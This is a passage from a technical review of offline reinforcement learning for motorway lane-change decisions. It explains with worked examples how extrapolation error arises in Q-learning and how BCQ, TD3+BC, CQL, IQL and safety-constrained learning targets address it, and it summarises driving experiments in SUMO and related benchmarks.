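If the maximum covered only the logged action, the target would be 0.8 + 0.95 × 8.0 = 8.4, which is correct because moving left is worse than staying. With the module on, the car stays behind the truck and incurs the 0.01 penalty, so the request to move left is worth 0.39 + 0.95 × 8.0 = 7.99. With the module off, the request is worth 0.39 because a crash ends the episode.

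The error of 1.425 carries over into the estimated value of keeping the lane in the earlier state, even though the log may contain that action thousands of times. An action's estimate can be wrong despite plenty of data on that action if the log has no data on another action available in the next state.

Estimates for unlogged actions can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum favors the high ones. If three actions are each worth 8.0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability, the highest estimate is 9.0 in seven cases out of eight and averages 8.75.

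Missing actions are the main source of extrapolation error, but Fujimoto and colleagues name two others. A small sample can misrepresent what follows an action, for example if the log contains a single tight lane change that happened to go well. Training also weights each situation by how often it appears in the log, so the network fits ordinary lane keeping more accurately than rare situations, even if the learned policy will spend much of its time in the rare ones.

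The error can occur even with data from a perfect driver. Fujimoto and colleagues construct a problem with two states. In the first, the best action is A, which earns a reward of 1 and leads to the second state. In the second, the best action is B, which earns nothing and leads back to the first. The log contains only these two steps. A simple learner that values an action by its logged examples has one example of each action, so it gives each action the same value in both states. With a discount factor of 0.95, it values A at 10.26 and B at 9.74, so it picks A in both states, although A earns nothing in the second.

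### How the error spreads

An error of 1.5 behind the truck becomes 1.425 one decision earlier, and k decisions earlier it is 1.5 × 0.95^k. It is still 0.90 ten decisions, or twenty seconds, earlier.

This error can change what the policy does long before the car reaches the truck. Suppose the car could have moved left earlier, into a large gap, for a true value of 9.0. That is higher than the 8.4 for keeping the lane but lower than the mistaken 9.825. The policy therefore drives up behind the truck, where the value estimate is wrong, and requests the dangerous lane change there.

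The error can also feed on itself. Behind the truck, each state looks much like the one before, and the values of keeping the lane and moving left share most of the network's weights, so they tend to rise together. If the estimate for moving left always stays 1.5 above the one for keeping the lane, the latter settles where

Q = 0.4 + 0.95 × (Q + 1.5)

which gives 36.5. Even a car that drove at its desired speed forever would earn only 20. An estimate above 20 is therefore a sure sign of trouble, and capping the targets at 20 is an easy precaution. However, a cap would not catch the estimate of 9.5 that started the problem. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) describes how such overestimates compound during training, until the policy is far from optimal or learning collapses completely.

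Online training would correct the mistake. The policy would request the move left, and the new transition would lower the estimate from 9.5 towards 7.99 or 0.39. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can even be useful online, because they lead the policy to try unfamiliar actions.

Their experiments show how much worse a learner does without such corrections. They trained two copies of DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, to control a simulated one-legged robot. One copy chose the robot's movements for a million steps, and both trained on the same growing set of transitions. The copy that never controlled the robot did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. In another test, DDPG trained on a million steps from a skilled policy, but it soon preferred movements that policy never made and failed to learn the task.

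### Why the smaller of two estimates is not enough

Huegle and colleagues trained two pairs of networks and used the smaller prediction in the target. This works well against random errors. Keeping the smaller of two independent estimates for each of the three actions above reduces the average overestimate from 0.75 to 0.16.

But two networks that train on the same log make similar mistakes about actions it leaves out, and neither network here has trained on a lane change into a small gap. If the second network estimates 9.3 for moving left behind the truck, the target falls only from 9.825 to 9.635, which is still 1.235 too high.

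*A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) tested this on simulated walking and running robots. TD3, which already takes the smaller of two estimates, performed poorly on fixed logs except on some from random policies. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern for SAC, which uses the same precaution. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, SAC scored 30.5 on data from a random policy controlling a simulated running robot, close to the 35.4 of the paper's own offline method. On data from a half-trained policy, SAC scored −4.3 and the paper's method scored 44.4.

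The exception for random data probably explains why the 2019 lane-change policies learned well without further restraint. Their collector tried lane changes in many kinds of traffic, so most unlogged actions were ones the safety module had blocked, and the module blocked them again in the tests.

Adding more networks helps only a little. Fujimoto and colleagues trained groups of 4 and 10 networks on a skilled policy's data, and taught a policy to choose the actions whose value estimates varied least across the networks. The estimates became stable, but the policy still chose actions outside the data. In a driving study, Mirchevska and colleagues used the smallest of three estimates, but the policies they trained without examples of failure still crashed.

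### BCQ: choosing only among logged actions

The most direct remedy is to leave unlogged actions out of the maximum. Fujimoto and colleagues' batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) does this with the target

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taken only over actions a′ that the log contains in s′

In the truck example, keeping the lane is the only such action, so the target is 8.4. A designer can instead restrict the maximum to actions that a safety rule permits, whether or not they are in the log.

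Traffic states never repeat exactly, so BCQ has to estimate which actions the log would contain in a similar state. For continuous actions, one network generates candidates that resemble the logged actions, another adjusts them within a small range, and the program picks the candidate with the highest estimated value. For three lane-change actions, it is simpler to train a network to predict how often the controller takes each one. The program then takes the maximum estimated value only over actions whose predicted probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most common action's.

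This fraction determines how closely the policy must follow the controller's usual choices. Suppose that in some type of traffic the controller keeps its lane 90% of the time and moves left 10% of the time, and that moving left is better. The ratio of moving left to keeping the lane is 0.11, so with a fraction of 0.3 the policy can never move left, even if the log contains 500 successful examples. With a fraction of 0.05 it can, but it can also choose rarer actions with little evidence behind them.

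The filter is also least reliable near the edge of what the safety module allows. If the log contains lane changes into 58-metre gaps but none into 56-metre gaps, a network that predicts the controller's choices will not learn a sharp boundary, so the filter will pass some lane changes into gaps just below the module's minimum.

BCQ can avoid a bad action if the log also contains a better one. In one test, the data came from a skilled policy that acted at random 30% of the time and had heavy noise added to its other actions. BCQ clearly outperformed this policy after training on only 100,000 of its transitions. But if a controller always waits too long behind slow trucks, the log contains no better action for BCQ to choose.

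### TD3+BC: adding an imitation term

Fujimoto and Gu left the value estimates of TD3 unchanged and altered the training of its policy, which is a separate network that outputs an action. In their version, TD3+BC (BC stands for behaviour cloning, or plain imitation), the policy maximises

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where π(s) is the policy's action and a is the logged one. The first part rewards actions with a high estimated value, and the second penalises the distance from what the controller did. The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of the value estimates, so that the balance does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

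The learning target described in *SelfBC* (2024) uses the smaller of two value estimates for the policy's next action, with a little noise added to the action. Keeping the policy near the data therefore also keeps most unlogged actions out of the target.

The imitation term limits the damage from a wrong value estimate but does not always prevent it. For example, if a policy requests a speed on a scale from −1 to 1 and its average value estimate is 8, λ is about 0.31. The best compromise between value and imitation is then 0.16 away from the controller's action if the estimated value rises by 1 per unit of action, and 0.63 away if it rises by 4. The formula gives the same result whether the steeper rise is real or an extrapolation error.

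For lane changes, the usual imitation term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the logged action. This term pushes the policy to copy all logged actions equally, whether good or bad. On a log like the one from 2019, it would pull the policy towards random lane changes. There is a hint of this problem in the robot experiments, where TD3+BC scored 10.2 on random data from the running robot, while Kumar and colleagues' method scored 21.7 in the same tests.

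Across fifteen robot datasets, TD3+BC had a total score of 979, compared with 764 for Kumar and colleagues' method and 595 for plain imitation. It also trained in 39 minutes instead of more than four hours. But Fujimoto and Gu found that every offline method they tested, including their own, produced policies whose results varied widely from one episode to the next, much more than those of policies trained online. This variation is a concern for driving, where the worst episodes matter more than the average. Fujimoto and Gu question whether offline learning is ready for safety-critical uses, and whether average scores are enough to judge it.

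### CQL: lowering the values of unlogged actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, corrects the estimates themselves. For discrete actions, training minimises

α [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_logged)] + ½ (Q(s, a_logged) − y)²

The sum runs over all actions. The first part is a penalty, weighted by α, that grows when any action has a higher estimate than the logged one. The second part is ordinary Q-learning.

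Suppose that behind the truck the estimates are 8.0 for keeping the lane, 9.5 for moving left and 7.0 for moving right. The logarithm is 9.77, so the bracket is 1.77. Each training step pushes the three estimates down, weighted by their shares of the exponential sum: 17% for keeping the lane, 77% for moving left and 6% for moving right. It also pushes the estimate for the logged action, keeping the lane, up with a weight of 100%. The estimate for moving left therefore falls quickly, and nothing in the data pushes it back up. The estimate for keeping the lane rises until the ordinary Q-learning part holds it near its target.

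As a result, CQL can learn something like the safety module's boundary from a log without a single crash. If the log records executed actions, the action in every state with a small gap is "keep lane", and training lowers the value of moving left there. But it also lowers the value of harmless actions that are missing from the log. If the controller never overtakes on the right, CQL lowers the value of overtaking on the right just as it does for cutting in, because the log doesn't show whether a missing action is dangerous or one that the controller's author disliked.

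Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL maximises the return estimated from the log, minus a penalty for departing from the controller. For a policy that always takes an action to which the controller gives probability β, the penalty in that state is proportional to 1/β − 1. This is 0.11 for an action that the controller takes 90% of the time and 9 for one that it takes 10% of the time, so CQL favours an unusual action only if its estimated return is much higher. If the policy that collects the data chooses evenly among three actions, the value is 2 for each, so the penalty favours none of them and CQL lowers the estimated values of only the actions that the safety module blocked. On this reasoning, CQL is better suited than an imitation term to a log of randomly chosen actions.

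CQL helps most when data are scarce. With 1% of the recorded play from the Atari game Q*bert, it scored 14,012, compared with 384 for a recent version of ordinary Q-learning. With 10% of the data, CQL still scored higher on three of the five games, but on Asterix it scored 156 and the same Q-learning method scored 189.

### IQL: learning only from logged actions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduces a method, IQL, that never computes a target from an unlogged action. It trains a second network, V(s), to estimate how good a state is, and uses this estimate in place of the maximum:

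y = r + γ V(s′)

IQL fits V with a lopsided squared error, which multiplies the error by τ when a logged action is better than V and by 1 − τ when it is worse. With τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the logged actions in a state, so IQL would only learn how good the controller is. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best logged action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ = 0.7 as a compromise between using the best logged actions and overreacting to noise in a limited sample.

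Suppose the lane beside the truck has a large gap, and moving left is worth 12.0 while staying is worth 8.0. If the controller does each half of the time, V is 10.0 for τ = 0.5, 10.8 for τ = 0.7 and 11.6 for τ = 0.9. If it moves left only 10% of the time, V for τ = 0.7 is 8.82. The estimated value of the state is therefore lower when the controller rarely overtakes, even though every logged overtaking manoeuvre went well.

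Q was never trained on unlogged actions and may be wrong about them, so the finished policy cannot just take the action with the highest Q. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes the usual last step, which is to imitate the logged actions with each one weighted by exp(w(Q − V)), so that the policy copies good actions more strongly than bad ones. With w = 1, each move left in the example counts 55 times as much as each decision to stay. If the controller moved left 10% of the time, the resulting policy does so 86% of the time. With w = 0.5, this falls to 45%, and a policy that takes its most probable action stays behind the truck.

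IQL strongly protects against invented values for unlogged actions, but it can only reweight the actions the controller took. It can still combine good parts of different runs, because the value function V carries value between successive logged steps.

If the log records proposed actions, none of the four methods guards against a request that the safety module blocked, because such a request counts as a logged action with a harmless result.

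### What the theory guarantees

Each published guarantee depends on what the log covers.

| Method | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ | The policy does at least as well as the controller from any logged state | The outcome of each action is fixed, and every logged next state is itself in the log unless the episode ends there |
| CQL | The estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value | The controller gives every action a positive probability in every logged state, and α is large enough |
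| CQL | The policy's return is at most an amount ζ below the controller's, with high probability | As above; ζ shrinks as the log contains more visits to each state |
| IQL | V approaches the value of the best logged action as τ approaches 1 | Only actions within the support count |

Fujimoto and Gu give no comparable theorem for TD3+BC.

The log can meet BCQ's condition without containing every action. But traffic is stochastic, so the same lane change can lead to different next states depending on what the other drivers do. Fujimoto and colleagues note that exact evaluation may then require infinitely many samples.

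A safety module breaks the condition for CQL because it gives blocked actions a probability of exactly zero. If the values are stored in a table, the estimates are still cautious, because the values of blocked actions keep falling. With a neural network this is less certain, because training on similar lane changes that the module allowed can keep those values from falling. The first CQL guarantee also covers only the average value over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a single action can still be too high.

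The allowance ζ is large for realistic logs. With a discount factor of 0.95, three actions, rewards of at most 1 and the theorem's unknown constants set to 1, the sampling part of ζ falls below 1 only after about 1.9 million visits to every state. The whole log in each 2019 study has 500,000 transitions. Kumar and colleagues call the result a "safe policy improvement", where "safe" means that the return is unlikely to fall far below the controller's. Because the 2019 reward has no term for crashes, even a perfect guarantee of this kind would cover speed but not crashes.

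### Evidence from driving data

D4RL, a 2020 collection of datasets by Fu and colleagues, includes two driving simulators. In the Flow tasks, the policy sets the acceleration of cars on a ring road or at a motorway merge, and the data come from random actions or from a controller based on the car-following model IDM. In the CARLA tasks, the policy uses camera images to follow a lane or cross a small town, and the data come from hand-written controllers.

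Lee, Eom and Kwon (2024) object in *AD4RL* that the Flow tasks leave out lane changes and unrealistically assume that safety modules can prevent all accidents. The objection applies equally to the 2019 logs. A good score on such data shows that a method can learn to keep traffic moving, but is weak evidence that the method avoids collisions.

Their own benchmark has 19 datasets of about a million transitions each, covering a motorway, a road that loses a lane, and a road where slower vehicles block the way. The policy controls both acceleration and lane changes, and an accident usually has the largest weight in the reward. One dataset comes from recordings of human drivers on US Highway 101. The datasets labelled "human-like" come from IDM combined with LC2013, SUMO's own lane-change model, so they are the closest match to a log from a rule-based controller. The table shows mean scores over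 five training runs on these human-like datasets. The imitation-term method is DDPG with the imitation term from TD3+BC.

| Method | Motorway | Lane reduction | Blocked road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 981 | 1,161 | 863 |
| Imitation term | 123 | 960 | 724 |
| BCQ | 798 | 1,450 | 1,391 |
| CQL | 766 | 470 | 1,082 |
| IQL | 1,146 | 1,444 | 1,105 |

IQL is the only one of the four offline methods that beats plain imitation on all three roads. The differences are uncertain, with margins on the motorway of about ±270 for IQL and ±478 for plain imitation. BCQ and IQL also look better than CQL here, which fits the idea that CQL's penalty has a large effect when the data come from a controller whose behaviour varies little. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives another reason to expect only modest gains, since it reports that offline algorithms of the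 time, trained on data from a single policy, failed to outperform that policy.

Lee and colleagues collected the motorway data labelled "random" with an untrained network, not by choosing actions at random in each step, so the data may cover few actions. This may explain why CQL scored −10 on them and BCQ scored 884, despite the argument that CQL suits random logs. Another method, EDAC, which uses a group of value networks, scored 946 on the blocked road with almost identical margins for all six datasets. This suggests that it learned the same fixed behaviour whatever the data contained. The benchmark reports scores, not collision rates, so it cannot show which method is safest.

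Mirchevska and colleagues relied on varied data, and their only restraint was to use the smallest of three value estimates. The log contained random trajectories, including failures, so it recorded the outcomes of many dangerous actions that the network would otherwise have had to extrapolate. Their policies drove through 80 SUMO scenarios with 10 to 80 other vehicles without colliding or leaving the road. In every traffic density they were faster on average than four other drivers, including a policy that chose among the three lane-change actions.

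Random actions produce useful data only if they are chosen from sensible manoeuvres. When Mirchevska and colleagues instead recorded random steering and throttle commands every 0.2 seconds, the car exceeded its physical limits or ended in failure in most of the data, and it never reached high speeds. A policy trained on this log could not drive without failing.

*Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, a 2025 study by Noguchi and Yamamoto of Toyota, provides the clearest driving evidence on restraining Q-learning. Their policy uses camera images to choose among 4,096 short trajectories. They tested it in simulated versions of 137 ordinary scenes and 20 dangerous ones, such as those where a vehicle approaches from the side. The data included collisions, each with a penalty of 10.

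Their imitation term pulls the learner towards trajectories that they interpolated from recordings of human drivers in the same places, rather than towards the policies that collected the data. Without this term, the policy collided in 87.3% of the dangerous scenes and completed 21.6% of its route in the ordinary ones. With a weight of 0.1, it collided in 29.9% and completed 52.8%. With a weight of 1, the collision rate rose to 48.8%.

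When the imitation term copied the data-collecting policies instead, route completion fell to 16.0%. Noguchi and Yamamoto call the resulting policy overly conservative, and it had the lowest collision rate in the dangerous scenes, at 17.9%. But it also collided in 69.3% of the ordinary scenes, so it seems to have copied bad driving as well as caution. A team with a crude data collector can follow their example and have the imitation term copy a better driver.

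They also varied the mixture of policies that collected the data. VAD is a driving network trained by imitation, and the noise randomly displaces its planned path. All the policies in the table used an imitation weight of 0.2.

| Source of the data | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Collisions, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| VAD, moderate noise | 40.7% | 45.0% |
| VAD, strong noise | 70.9% | 69.4% |
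| Random policy | 67.0% | 74.2% |
| VAD with moderate noise, plus random policy | 72.0% | 74.7% |
| VAD with moderate noise, plus VAD with strong noise | 46.5% | 28.1% |

Mixing two noise levels led to far fewer collisions than either level alone, while adding random driving increased route completion but led to many more collisions. Noguchi and Yamamoto suggest that driving straight on looks good next to the absurd actions in random data, so the policy learns to keep going even when it should stop. This is plausible but untested, and 20 dangerous scenes are too few to rank mixtures with much confidence. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more randomness in a log always makes the trained policy safer, though random lane changes in SUMO are much less absurd than random trajectories on a city street.

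### Continuing online from the controller

Extrapolation error persists when the policy gets no new experience, so a team with a simulator can let the policy drive after an initial phase guided by the controller. Zhang and colleagues did this in their simulated traffic trap, where the car has to drop back to get around two slow vehicles. The share of each training batch drawn from the controller's log fell from 60% to zero over 1,000 episodes. Logged actions earned a bonus of 2. A penalty also kept the policy close to a softened version of the controller, which gave its preferred action a 90% probability and divided the rest among the other eight. This penalty weakened during training.

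They then tested the parts separately. Without the controller's help, the learner never escaped the trap, even with the penalty. With the logged data alone, it escaped every time but collided in 5% of the tests. With both, it no longer collided and earned an average return of 44.9, compared with 24.7 for the controller. It had copied the controller's useful habit and also improved on its habits. The tests used the same settings as training, so they do not show how the policy would cope with other traffic.

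The discount factor may help explain why CQL, trained on the log alone, never escaped the trap. Zhang and colleagues list a value of 0.8, and their simulation runs at two steps per second. A reward five seconds away therefore counts for only 11% of an immediate one, so braking now to drive faster later is hardly worthwhile. If CQL used the same setting, staying in the trap may have been the best policy under its objective. The online method had a bonus for the controller's actions, which could offset this effect. Anyone comparing offline methods on a long manoeuvre should first check that the discount factor makes the manoeuvre worth doing.

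Online training corrects errors only if the simulator lets their consequences happen. If SUMO's safety module stays on, a request to cut in produces another harmless "keep lane" step. In the truck example, the estimated value of cutting in then settles near 7.99, far above the 0.39 it is worth without the module.

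## Building the safety rule into the learning target

In the truck example, Q-learning estimates the value of a lane change that SUMO's gap check would never let the car make. The programmer already knows the rule, so this estimate is unnecessary. A program can apply the rule when the trained policy picks an action, or earlier, inside the learning target. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020), from the same Freiburg and BMW group as the 2019 studies, compared these options in SUMO.

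### The same rule at the end or throughout

Let S(s) be the set of actions that the rules permit in state s. Safe policy extraction leaves training unchanged and applies the rules only to the finished policy, which picks

π(s) = argmax Q(s, a), taken only over actions a in S(s)

where argmax means the action with the highest value. Constrained Q-learning picks its actions in the same way, but it also restricts the learning target:

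y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taken only over actions a′ in S(s′)

Neither policy carries out a forbidden action. With the unrestricted target, however, the values are calculated as if the car could take forbidden actions later, even though it is not allowed to.

Kalweit and colleagues show the downside of this with a small decision problem in which all the reward comes at the end. At the first fork, the lower path leads safely to a reward of 2. The upper path leads to a second fork, where one branch passes through an unsafe state to a reward of 3 and the other leads safely to a reward of 1. The table ignores discounting.

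| Method | Value of the upper path | Value of the lower path | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 3 | 2 | Takes the unsafe branch, reward 3 |
| Safe policy extraction | 3 | 2 | Goes up, finds the unsafe branch closed, reward 1 |
| Constrained Q-learning | 1 | 2 | Goes down, reward 2 |

The check at the end comes too late, because the better safe path is no longer reachable by the second fork. The same thing happens in the truck example, where the guess about cutting in later made staying in the lane look better than moving left early. With safe policy extraction, the car drives up behind the truck and stays there because the lane change is now forbidden. With the constrained target, staying is worth 8.4, and the car moves left while there is room.

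In a larger version of the problem, with up to ten tempting branches, a learner using the constrained target needed fewer samples than one given an unlimited penalty for entering an unsafe state. The reduction was 25% with one branch and up to 90% with ten. On a log filtered by a safety module, the penalty would almost never apply, whereas the constrained target needs only the rule and the logged next state.

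### Which guesses the restriction removes

When the car is behind the truck, the constrained target excludes the network's estimate of 9.5 for cutting in and uses the value of 8.0 for keeping the lane. The estimate for cutting in may stay wrong, but neither the target nor the policy uses it, so the error cannot spread to earlier states.

The restriction does not prevent overestimates of actions that the rule permits but the log lacks. Suppose the controller never overtook on the right. The right lane beside the truck has a large gap, and moving there has a true value of 7.0, but the network's estimate is 9.5. The gap check permits the move, so the target is again 9.825. Preventing this ordinary extrapolation error also requires one of the restraints from the previous section. The simplest combination takes the maximum only over actions that the rule permits and that BCQ's filter finds in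 similar logged states.

The same problem arises when the safety rule in the learning target is looser than the module that filtered the data. SUMO requires a gap of 57 m when a car doing 24 m/s moves in behind one doing 12 m/s. If the rule in the target accepts 40 m, it permits lane changes into gaps of 40 to 57 m, but the log contains none. The rule in the target should therefore be at least as strict as the module. Kalweit and colleagues used their own planner and do not report how closely it agreed with SUMO's gap check.

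### The experiment in SUMO

The set-up followed the July 2019 study, with the same Deep Sets network and simulator settings, except that the other drivers now tended to keep right. A random exploratory policy collected 500,000 transitions, and every method trained on this log for 2.5 million gradient steps. The reward depended only on speed, without the earlier charge of 0.01 for a lane change. Three constraints replaced it:

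- A lane change had to be safe according to the planner and could not leave the road.
- The car had to move right if its own lane and the lane to the right were both free for at least 10 seconds of driving at the desired speed. It could not move left if its own lane and the left lane were free for that long.
- The car could make at most two lane changes in 10 seconds, or five decisions.

The last constraint depends on future actions, so the network also has to forecast them. It learns J₁, the number of lane changes in the current step (0 or 1), and builds up longer forecasts with

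J_h(s, a) = j + J_{h−1}(s′, a*)

where j is 1 for a lane change and 0 otherwise, and a* is the permitted action with the highest value in the next state. An action passes if J₅ is at most 2. The forecast covers a fixed number of steps and needs no discounting, so the designer can state the limit directly as a number of lane changes.

Kalweit and colleagues compared constrained Q-learning with safe policy extraction and with two methods that penalise violations, one through the reward and the other through the training loss. They tried 50 settings of each penalty method, and the resulting policies were either fast with many violations or slow with few. In the final test, with 20 to 80 vehicles and ten training runs per method, only constrained Q-learning satisfied every constraint at every step. It also drove fast and varied least between runs.

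Safe policy extraction did worst. In all ten runs the car stayed in its initial lane and never changed lanes.

The paper gives no detailed reason for this, but the lane-change limit may be responsible. Suppose Q-learning without the limit produces a policy that changes lanes in half of its steps, which this reward does not penalize. If the car keeps its lane now, the five-step forecast is 0 + 4 × 0.5 = 2 lane changes, which passes the check. If it changes lanes now, the forecast is 3, which fails. The check therefore permits only "keep lane" at every step, even though the car has not changed lanes once. With the constrained target, the forecast is based on a policy that respects the limit, so the predicted number of lane changes can fall during training.

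The 2019 policies support this reading, because they also trained with an unrestricted target and drove with a safety check, and they overtook well. The failure of safe policy extraction is therefore good evidence against adding a forecast-based limit only after training, but much weaker evidence against adding a simple gap check at that stage.

All the compared methods drove with the safety check on, and SUMO's own controller kept the distance to the car ahead. No method could break the safety rule, so the comparison covers speed, keeping right and the number of lane changes. It does not show which policy would avoid collisions without the check. Constrained Q-learning has no obvious advantage in that case, since training never corrects its estimates for forbidden actions. In the example of the car behind the truck, cutting in has an estimate of 9.5, which would be the highest of any action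 with the check off.

### Learning from human drivers

The group also trained constrained Q-learning on highD, the drone recordings of German motorways. They extracted the five seconds before and after each lane change from 147 hours of video and divided these clips into two-second steps. This gave about 20,000 transitions, or 11 hours of driving, with about 5,000 lane changes.

They tested the resulting policy in SUMO. It did as well as the policy trained on simulated data with 20 to 40 vehicles, but worse with 50 or more. It also beat safe policy extraction trained in simulation, but that baseline never changed lanes. The result is encouraging for such a small log, though every clip contains a lane change, so the log lacks long stretches of ordinary lane keeping.

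Human drivers sometimes break the rules that a designer wants to impose. The constrained target can handle such data because it checks the actions available in the next state, regardless of what the logged driver did there. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020) tested a related case, in which the learner receives no reward and must infer one from an expert's choices. The expert was a DeepSet-Q policy that had no keep-right rule. After training on 50,000 of its transitions with the rule in the target, the new policy drove only slightly slower than the expert and never broke the rule. About half an hour of driving, or 1,000 transitions, was enough for good results.

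In the same study, ordinary constrained Q-learning did much worse with the true reward and the same number of training steps. The successful SUMO experiment had used ten times as many transitions and 25 times as many steps. Restricting the target prevents one kind of error, but the method still needs a large enough log and enough training steps.

### Is staying in the lane always safe?

Kalweit and colleagues assume that driving straight is always safe, so at least one action always passes the safety check and the maximum in the target is always defined. The assumption is nearly true in SUMO, because the speed controller normally prevents a car from hitting the one ahead.

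On a real road, the car ahead may swerve and reveal a stationary vehicle 70 m away. At 24 m/s on a wet surface, with a half-second reaction time and braking of 4.5 m/s², our car needs 76 m to stop. If the left lane is empty, moving over is safer than staying, but the rule classifies both actions as safe. The learner also gets no signal that the states leading to this situation are dangerous, because the log contains no crash and the rule does not mark "keep lane" as dangerous.

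Without this assumption, some states may be dead ends, with no safe action available. A check that looks only one step ahead can permit an action that leads into one. Rastgoftar (2026), in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, removes dead ends before training. His method divides flight conditions into about 10,000 states, deletes every state from which no safe action leads to a remaining state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The learning target then uses only actions that stay within the remaining set, so optimistic values of forbidden actions do not spread. The published simulation shows a recovery without a violation but does not include a comparison with an unrestricted target.

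Traffic is harder to treat this way because the outcome depends on other drivers. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a guarantee requires a model that covers all safety-relevant behaviour, and a safe action in every state the system can reach. Researchers often settle for "legal safety", which does not count unavoidable collisions caused by others as failures. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method that switches to adaptive cruise control when no safe action remains. This fallback still relies on staying in the lane and braking.

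### Do other cars keep their speed?

The planner in the SUMO experiment predicts traffic by assuming that other cars hold a constant speed. *Lane Change Decision-Making through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a similar rule that also assumes other cars stay in their lanes, and presents it as a way to assure "absolute security". The rule can't assure that, because two cars moving into the same gap from opposite sides would both pass the check.

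Assuming constant speed can also make a gap look safer than it is. Suppose our car moves in 20 m ahead of a human driver, with both cars doing 24 m/s. The planner predicts that the gap will stay at 20 m, but a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds needs 36 m in case our car brakes hard. In other cases, the assumption can make a gap look more dangerous than it is. A car 40 m behind and closing at 6 m/s would reach our car in under seven seconds at constant speed, but most drivers would slow down. A rule that forbids moving in ahead of that car makes overtaking look less valuable than it is.

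*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines the safe distance by assuming that the car in front brakes as hard as it can and that the car behind needs time to react. In the example, this definition would require the full 36 m. It is the better starting point for a driving log, even though it rules out more lane changes.

### Newer learning targets

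Constrained Q-learning ignores the values of forbidden actions. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, instead give such actions a value of zero:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) if action a is safe in state s, and y = 0 otherwise

For a finite table of states and actions, the values provably converge to those of the best policy under the restriction. The proof requires rewards that are never negative, so that zero is the lowest possible value. The 2019 reward almost meets this condition and would meet it fully with 0.01 added at every step.

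This target suits a fixed log because the program can check all three lane-change actions in every logged state and train the values of the forbidden ones towards 0 without any new driving. The estimate for cutting in behind the truck would fall from 9.5 towards 0. A neural network will probably smooth out the jump at the minimum gap, where the value goes from 0 to perhaps 9.

In tests on small grid worlds and similar tasks, the method reached the required probability of safety in almost every case. But when the programmer supplies no model, the method learns which actions are unsafe from violations, and a collision-free log contains no violations.

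Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, address data without unsafe transitions directly. Their target weights each action by b, the probability that the data-collecting controller takes it:

y = r + γλ ln Σ b(a′ | s′) exp(Q(s′, a′)/λ)

A small share of random choice keeps every b above zero. Suppose that behind the truck b is 0.98 for keeping the lane and 0.01 for each lane change, and that the estimate for moving right is 7.0. With λ = 1 the target is 8.43, close to the correct 8.4. With λ = 0.2 it is 8.96, so the protection depends heavily on λ. The method covers permitted but unlogged actions as well as blocked ones, but like CQL it does not distinguish dangerous actions from those the controller merely avoided.

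On CartPole with two possible actions, the method learned to balance the pole, while most of the offline methods in the comparison failed or were unstable. It did less well with continuous actions and a controller estimated from a dataset, where some of the other methods benefited from extrapolating beyond the data.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) combines a safety rule with a check on the amount of data. The method estimates from the log how likely each action is to lead to an unsafe state, adds a margin for sampling error, and forbids actions whose worst-case risk is too high. For actions that appear only a few times in the log, the new policy keeps the controller's probabilities, after removing any forbidden actions.

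The safety restriction mostly improved both average and worst-case results, especially with little data, over 1,000 repetitions on each of four small benchmarks. In a version of Pac-Man, the worst 1% of runs with the restriction did better than the average run without it.

The method requires knowing in advance which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. A tight estimate also requires many examples. In a model with 100 possible transitions and an overall error probability of 10%, an estimate accurate to within five percentage points takes about 1,520 logged examples of the same action in the same state. If no action meets the risk limit, the program permits those that come closest, but the formal guarantee assumes this never happens. A driving version would also have to group similar motorway states, and a dangerous gap could end up in the same group as a harmless one.

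## Keeping, changing or removing the safety module after training

After training, a team can let the policy drive with the safety module that filtered its data, with a different module, or with none.

If the module stays the same, each request has the same effect as in the log. The policy should therefore drive about as well as it did in tests with that module, as long as the traffic is similar.

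If the safety module is made stricter after training, it blocks some lane changes that always succeeded in the log. The policy therefore overestimates the value of requesting them, and the car gets stuck more often than its value estimates imply. If the module is made looser, it allows some lane changes that the log never contained. The policy's value estimates for these are extrapolated from other data, and the module no longer blocks the bad ones.

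Without the module, the car carries out every request. In the earlier example of a blocked lane change, the request was worth 7.49 with the module on and 0.74 with it off. For the 2019 policies, removing the module can only mean switching off the gap check before lane changes, because the policies have no braking action and depend on SUMO's speed control. Without that control, a car travelling at 24 m/s would hit a car 57 m ahead travelling at 12 m/s in less than five seconds.

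### Policies that trained behind a module and then lost it

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) ran the removal test closest to the 2019 studies in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*. For each task they deleted one car from the highD recordings and had a PPO agent drive from that car's first position to its last, choosing when to change lanes. The agent lost 100 points for a crash and also lost points for driving too close to another vehicle.

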